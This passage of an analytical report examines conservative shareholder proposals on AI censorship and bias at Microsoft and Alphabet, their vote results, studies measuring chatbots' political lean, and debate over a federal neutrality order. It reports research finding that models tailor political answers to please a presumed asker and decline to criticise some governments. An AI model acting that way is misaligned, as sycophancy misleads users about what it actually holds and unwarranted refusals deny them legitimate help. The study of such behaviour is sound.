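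FEP's evidence is strongest for the early steps of its argument. Microsoft's announcement describes the program, and a Europol notice describes a large operation to refer online hate speech for removal. The notice shows that a partner polices speech, but not that it does so through Microsoft's program. On European censorship, FEP cites a *Times* report of 30 arrests a day in Britain over offensive online messages, and articles from conservative outlets. It also cites *Matal v. Tam*, a U.S. Supreme Court decision, but that case concerns what American law protects and is not evidence of what European governments do.

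The link between Microsoft and censorship is much weaker. FEP relies on a demand for documents from Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, and on an article accusing Microsoft of "helping to build the censorship industry". The demand is not a finding of censorship, and both items predate June 2025, so neither can be about this program.

The estimate of the cost is even weaker. FEP's main comparison is Facebook's loss of about $134 billion in market value after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained users' personal data. That scandal was about privacy rather than censorship. FEP cites a CBS News article for the figure, and the article's headline is about Facebook's share price recovering all of the loss.

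Microsoft's board recommended voting against the proposal. It described the program as an extension of existing work with governments, mainly sharing intelligence about ransomware and about attacks from Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. It said the partnership with the CyberPeace Institute was announced at the same time but was not strictly part of the program. The board did not see how helping governments resist cyberattacks would chill free speech. It also said outside assessors already review the company's record on free expression for the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, investors, academics and human rights groups.

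The reply is fairly convincing about cyberattacks, but it does not mention Europol. It also says that the program covers "deliberate foreign influence operations". These consist largely of speech, so somebody has to decide which posts belong to a hostile government's campaign and which come from citizens who happen to agree with it. The need for that judgment would have supported FEP's concern better than Cambridge Analytica, but FEP did not bring it up.

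In *Microsoft's Censorship Denials Just Raise More Questions*, Padfield replied that the board had dismissed the matter. He complained that Microsoft never discussed the proposal with FEP beyond sending its opposition statement, and he asked whether the Global Network Initiative included any conservative voices. He conceded that nobody claimed "definitive proof" that governments would use the program for censorship, and that the fears might prove unfounded. But because "silence only invites suspicion", he thought this made a report more necessary.

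A request for a risk assessment needs some reason to examine this partnership in particular, though it doesn't need proof that the harm has occurred. Activists on the left also file requests without such proof. If a partner's other activities and a company's silence are reason enough, almost any work with a European government would justify a request.

### Bias in the models, and the votes

Another filer, Ridgeline Research, brought the more usual complaint about woke AI to the same Microsoft ballot. Acting for an investment fund, the American Conservative Values ETF, it asked for a report on how the company oversees the risk of generative AI being biased against religious or political views. Its supporting statement cites the Gemini images, complaints that Microsoft's Copilot refused questions about elections, and Microsoft's rule against generating content that "insults, targets, or excludes"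 people on grounds such as gender identity. Microsoft's board replied that the company already tests for effects on free expression and publishes reports on responsible AI, but it gave no results from any test for political or religious bias.

FEP backed this proposal but did not file it. Inspire Investing, a Christian investment firm, had made a nearly identical request to Alphabet earlier in 2025. PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*, an entry in the investor network's database, gives the text and the result. FEP's own 2026 proposal at Alphabet concerned the viewpoints of the company's leaders, not its AI models.

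The table gives the votes on these proposals and on the others that shareholders considered at Microsoft's December 2025 meeting. FEP's positions come from the statement it issued that day, *Microsoft Shareholders Push for Stricter Oversight of European Security Program* (National Center for Public Policy Research). A dash means that the statement contains no recommendation. The Microsoft figures for 2025 are the final results in Microsoft (2025). The 2024 figure comes from the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), another conservative group that files shareholder proposals.

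| Subject of the proposal | Company and year | Filer | Votes in favour | FEP's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship risk in the European Security Program | Microsoft, 2025 | FEP | 0.79% | For |
| Religious and political bias in generative AI | Microsoft, 2025 | Ridgeline Research | 0.69% | For |
| Use of outside data to train AI | Microsoft, 2025 | NLPC | 13.36% | For |
| Data centres in countries with poor human rights records | Microsoft, 2025 | An individual shareholder | 27.48% | – |
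| Checks on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Microsoft, 2025 | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary and others | 26.34% | Against |
| AI tools for oil and gas production | Microsoft, 2025 | As You Sow and others | 8.75% | Against |
| Religious and political bias in generative AI | Alphabet, 2025 | Inspire Investing | 0.46% | – |
| Use of outside data to train AI | Microsoft, 2024 | NLPC | 36% | – |

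Founder control explains little of the Alphabet result, since 0.46 per cent support overall is still only about 1 per cent among outside shareholders. Support was just as low at Microsoft, where no founder holds a comparable block of votes. About as many Microsoft shares abstained on FEP's proposal as voted for it.

Conservatives sometimes blame such results on the progressive politics of the big asset managers, which vote a large number of shares for their clients. That may be part of the explanation, but NLPC is conservative too, and its proposal won 17 times as much support as FEP's at the same meeting. NLPC wrote mostly about privacy, copyright and the risk of lawsuits, which might worry an investor of any politics. However, NLPC's support fell from 36 to 13 per cent in a year, so a single vote is an unreliable measure of how much shareholders care about a subject.

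Microsoft's shareholders showed some concern about censorship. More than a quarter of the votes went to the proposal on data centres, which dealt largely with Saudi Arabia's control of the internet and its prosecution of people for what they write online. That proposal cited a specific country, a finished data centre and a State Department report. The proposal on customers' misuse of AI also had concrete evidence behind it, since Microsoft had by then disabled some services to Israel's defence ministry after finding violations of its terms. FEP's proposal was based on a possibility, as Padfield acknowledged. Nobody has asked the voters for their reasons, but the difference in evidence probably accounts for some of the difference in votes.

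The votes are weak evidence of whether Microsoft's or Google's models are biased, because a shareholder may believe that they are and still think a report useless. Anima, an asset manager, stated in PRI's database that it would oppose the Alphabet proposal because another item on the ballot dealt with shareholders' concerns more fully and without duplicating effort. The low votes do matter for later meetings, because support under 1 per cent is too low to stop a company from excluding proposals on the same subject.

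### FEP and catastrophic risk

The harms FEP names in these documents are racial preferences in hiring and other decisions, suppression of lawful speech, foreign influence over what Americans may say, and the resulting damage to a company's reputation and share price. It doesn't mention loss of control over AI or AI's help with weapons. The closest it comes to a general warning is in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Shareholders Raise Censorship Concerns About Microsoft’s European Entanglements*, where Bennett Nuss, an FEP associate, says that AI will probably permanently change how people use computers and that its developers must not be "willfully blind" to foreseeable effects. He singles out the automatic curtailment of speech.

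FEP had only one place on Microsoft's ballot, so its decision to use that place on censorship is fair evidence of its priorities. This does little to show that FEP thinks catastrophic risk is unimportant, because the documents contain no argument against taking such risk seriously. The documents are also limited to a proposal, two commentaries and some press statements, nearly all by Padfield. FEP publishes the reasons for its voting recommendations separately, in an app called ProxyNavigator, and the National Center writes about many subjects other than shareholder votes.

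FEP's support for NLPC's proposal is some evidence that FEP cares about more than ideology. In the proposal, NLPC starts from the "substantial risks" of AI and asks Microsoft to assess the danger that improper use of data poses to "public welfare" as well as to the company. The risks it then describes are to privacy and property, which are serious but far from catastrophic.

No proposal on that ballot was about Microsoft losing control of its models or about their use in building weapons of mass destruction, so FEP's recommendations there don't indicate how it would have voted on one. Of the two proposals FEP opposed, the one on oil and gas concerned Microsoft's contribution to climate change. The other, on customers' misuse, cited reports that Israel's military had used Microsoft's AI and cloud services in attacks on civilians in Gaza, and that Chinese companies Microsoft once mentored had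 later supplied surveillance tools to police in Xinjiang. These are grave harms, but they come from governments using AI that works as intended, and the accusations against Israel alone would have been enough for many conservatives to oppose the proposal.

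## What critics object to, and what the evidence on political bias shows

Critics of the campaign against woke AI mostly write about the July 2025 order or the charge of bias in general, and seldom about FEP. Olson comes closest to criticising FEP's method in a June 2025 Bloomberg column, *Alphabet's AI critics are asking the wrong questions*, though she doesn't name the project. She faults three shareholder proposals at Alphabet, including Inspire Investing's request for a report on religious and political bias, because they would let the company assess itself. She argues that outside auditors should examine AI systems before release. Her objection also applies to FEP's request to Microsoft, which asked the board to report on the company's own program. FEP could easily address it by requesting an independent audit instead of a report.

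### Do chatbots lean left?

Language models lean left on most political tests. In 2024 the researcher David Rozado gave 24 models 11 political orientation tests, questionnaires that convert multiple-choice answers into a position on a political scale. Twenty-three models came out left of centre, and the exception was one that its developer had deliberately trained to lean right. Burtell and Mahmood put this result first in their evidence of bias. Burtell told Fox News that "what we found was a general ideological bias" (Macias, 2026, *The AI you use every day is biased*), but their paper gathers other people's findings and reports no new tests. One of those findings is that right-leaning outlets supply less than 1 per cent of the news citations in AI answers, which is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the news those outlets produce.

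Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked users to judge chatbots' written answers because few people give a chatbot a questionnaire. In the study, described in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed Americans the answers without naming the models. The 10,007 participants made 180,126 evaluations, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Participants rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, and those of Musk's xAI second. One answer, from an Alibaba model, said that abolishing the death penalty "shows that human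 life is always valuable" and left out deterrence and the victims' families.

The Democrats' ratings are the most telling part of this study, because people are less likely to notice a slant towards their own side. An accurate answer can look partisan to someone who dislikes it, so a perceived slant is not always a fault. But most of the questions were about values, and answers to such questions can present more than one side without getting a fact wrong. When the researchers told models to be neutral, users found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

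In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put the researchers' questions to six newer models. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care. It gave exclusively right-leaning arguments only once. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, although the *Post* had asked each model each question five times and found the results fairly stable. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. The word limit probably makes one-sided answers more likely, but Google's Gemini included both sides within the limit in 93 per cent of its answers.

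The companies' own tests give much milder results. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compared six models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as persuasive essays for a Democratic health policy and a Republican one. Another AI model judged whether the two responses were equally thorough and well supported. The table shows these scores beside the *Post*'s figures for each model, as listed in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

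| Maker | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 (Schaul) | Even-handedness score, November 2025 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 89% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek | 70% (V4 Pro) | – |
| Gab | 50% (Arya) | – |
| Anthropic | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Meta | – | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) |

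Both columns can be right, because a model may write equally well for either party and still give a partisan answer when asked what it thinks. Anthropic mainly tested the first kind of behaviour and the *Post* the second. Anthropic's comparison also favoured its own models, because it ran them with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, though Gemini still came top. The choice of judge mattered less, since GPT-5 agreed with Anthropic's grading model on 92 per cent of the cases they both judged.

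OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports the most favourable figures. It used about 500 prompts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones from the left and the right. An OpenAI model graded the answers for five faults, such as stating political opinions as its own or covering only one side. GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent better than earlier models, and OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. But most of those answers have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, the estimate would mean that fewer than 1 per cent of political answers showed signs of bias. That is still far below the *Post*'s 80 per cent, so differences in the questions, the length of the answers and the definition of bias must account for much of the gap.

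### Questionnaires, open answers and intent

Results for Arya, the chatbot of the right-wing social network Gab, suggest how much a test's format can matter. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with two quizzes in the autumn of 2025. Arya placed at the far right on both, and one classed it as a "faith and flag conservative". In the *Post*'s test the following June, it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The dates and questions differed, and Gab may have changed the model in between. Still, training a model to pick conservative options from a list does not necessarily change how it writes a paragraph. Arya also changed its answers to 42.5 per cent of the quiz questions when the researchers repeated them.

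A forced choice also prevents a chatbot from giving both sides or declining to choose, as a balanced one normally would. Gemini, which did best on open answers, refused the quizzes altogether and so could not be scored on them. Rozado has made a similar criticism of such tests in a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, where he combined them with three other kinds of measurement.

Small changes to a questionnaire can also change a model's score. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz of 62 statements, in 14 languages and 300 set-ups. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the results. The direction of the lean is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

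Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that measured bias also depends on who seems to be asking. They gave six models 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and measured which party's answers each model came closer to. Their measure of distance is roughly how far, and for how many people, answers would have to move along the scale to turn one pattern of answers into the other. With no information about who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the asker identified as a progressive Democrat.

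Törnberg and Schimmel think the models guess who is asking and adjust their answers to suit. When asked what answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. Most also guessed that the questioner was a researcher or pollster. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, part of the measured lean comes from the models tailoring their answers to please a presumed academic.

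That can only be part of the explanation. A model might treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, which Törnberg and Schimmel partly accept. More importantly, when the questioner claimed to be an ordinary American or a retiree, the answers moved right by less than a tenth as much as they did for the conservative Republican. Ordinary users who don't mention their politics would probably still get left-leaning answers, while those who say they are conservative may get quite different ones.

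None of these measurements shows that a company wanted its model to have a political lean, and Grok is good evidence that a model can develop one against its maker's wishes. Musk has promoted Grok as an anti-woke chatbot, but Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans rated it the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. The Brookings researchers blame training text from sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The Decoder suggests that xAI may also have trained Grok on other chatbots' answers.

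Companies can still intervene on particular subjects. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates. Gemini's results suggest that a company can also reduce the lean across subjects. If its rivals have not done so after years of complaints, they may have given the problem a low priority, which would not mean they planned the lean.

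### Can a government buyer require neutrality?

Critics of the order mainly object that officials will decide what counts as neutral. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025), a commentary from the week after the signing, calls "ideological bias" a charged but legally vague term that leaves developers guessing what will satisfy the government. It argues that this violates the First Amendment and compares the policy to Chinese rules that make AI conform to Communist Party ideology.

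The comparison with China is exaggerated, because the order governs purchases and a company that ignores it can still sell its chatbot to everyone else. The worry about vagueness is better founded. The commentary describes letters that Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey wrote that the answers appeared to "disregard objective historical facts". No objective ranking of presidents on antisemitism exists, so he was treating an unwelcome opinion as a factual error. Bailey was a state official and was not applying the order, but a federal official could read "truth-seeking" the same way. The later contract guidance gives vendors a clearer list of documents to supply but doesn't define how much slant is too much.

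Defenders can reply that a buyer may choose what it buys. An agency that wants a summary of public comments has good reason to refuse a model that adds rebuttals. The Supreme Court has accepted some conditions on government funding and rejected others. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it let the government fund family-planning projects on condition that they did not counsel patients about abortion. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule requiring groups that took money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the funded work to the groups' own beliefs. Both cases concerned grants, so they are only a guide to purchases. By their reasoning, though, the order is legally safer if a vendor can give agencies a separately configured model than if it must change the model it sells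 to the public.

Critics also object that the order defines ideology from one side. It names progressive ideas such as intersectionality and "transgenderism", but none associated with the right. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, gives critics more reason for suspicion. It directs NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. Defenders can point out that the order's principle covers every ideology, and that the White House budget office dropped the mention of DEI from its guidance. That improves the text, but how fairly agencies will apply it remains unknown.

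A deeper objection is that nobody can build a neutral model. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) argues that moderate opinions are political positions too, and that developers make many choices that can each introduce bias. Because neutrality can be a matter of degree, the paper concludes that developers should aim to approximate it. Judges can't be perfectly impartial either, but people reasonably demand that they try. Similarly, the fact that no model can be perfectly neutral is a poor reason to tolerate one that argues for one side 80 per cent of the time.

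A demand for two sides is difficult to enforce because somebody has to decide which questions have two sides. When the *Post* asked models whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Some readers will call that balance and others a failure of judgment. On other subjects, presenting two sides may conflict with the order's own demand for scientific accuracy.

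Disclosure avoids much of this difficulty and is the defenders' best answer, since the order lets vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by publishing their instructions and test results. Buyl and colleagues, in a study quoted by Discover Magazine, also suggest that regulation focus on transparency about design choices, because neutrality probably cannot be enforced. The quality of the disclosure matters, and the Brookings researchers complain that outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI and Anthropic built their bias tests. The complaint fits OpenAI better, because Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions for others to use.

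So far the order has changed the chatbots less than either side expected. The Brookings quizzes showed no meaningful move to the right in any mainstream chatbot except Grok, and the *Post* still found a lean to the left eleven months after Trump signed the order. The order may have encouraged more testing. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its efforts at neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against woke AI.

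### Does the complaint about bias displace other risks?

The Brookings commentary also argues that the order turns work against discrimination into a political offence. AI systems have produced discriminatory results in hiring, health care, lending, housing and criminal justice, and the commentary asks whether developers who correct them will lose federal contracts for being too "woke". The order's list of suspect concepts gives some grounds for this fear. But the order also condemns discrimination by race or sex, and the Department of Energy's contract terms require tests for demographic as well as ideological bias. The criticism applies more directly to FEP, because Padfield wants the order to treat some corrections for unequal results as ideological in themselves.

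Conservatives can answer that control over information is a serious risk, and some of the best evidence for this has little to do with progressive politics. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. According to the Associated Press (2026), Claude would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against China's leader, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. The board did not establish whether anyone intended this, but Americans who use these models may still face limits that resemble foreign censorship laws. FEP feared something similar from Microsoft's work in Europe, though that concerned different governments and FEP's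 own example is less well supported.

How much a slant matters also depends on how people use chatbots. A March 2026 survey by the Polarization Research Lab found that few Americans use AI directly to understand politics, but nearly half use it at least occasionally for news. For those readers, factual errors may do as much harm as a slant. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, May 2026) reported a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

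Critics' second claim about displacement is that talk of "woke AI" lets officials dismiss safety limits as politics. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic partly supports this. Anthropic refused a contract that did not explicitly rule out using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump accused "leftwing nut jobs" at the company of trying to strong-arm the department, and that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called its chief executive "an ideological lunatic".

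These remarks treat a disagreement about weapons and surveillance as a matter of left-wing ideology, which is what the critics allege. None of the officials Kahn quotes called the limits in the contract "woke". David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, used the word when he accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations", but he was attacking the company's support for state AI laws.
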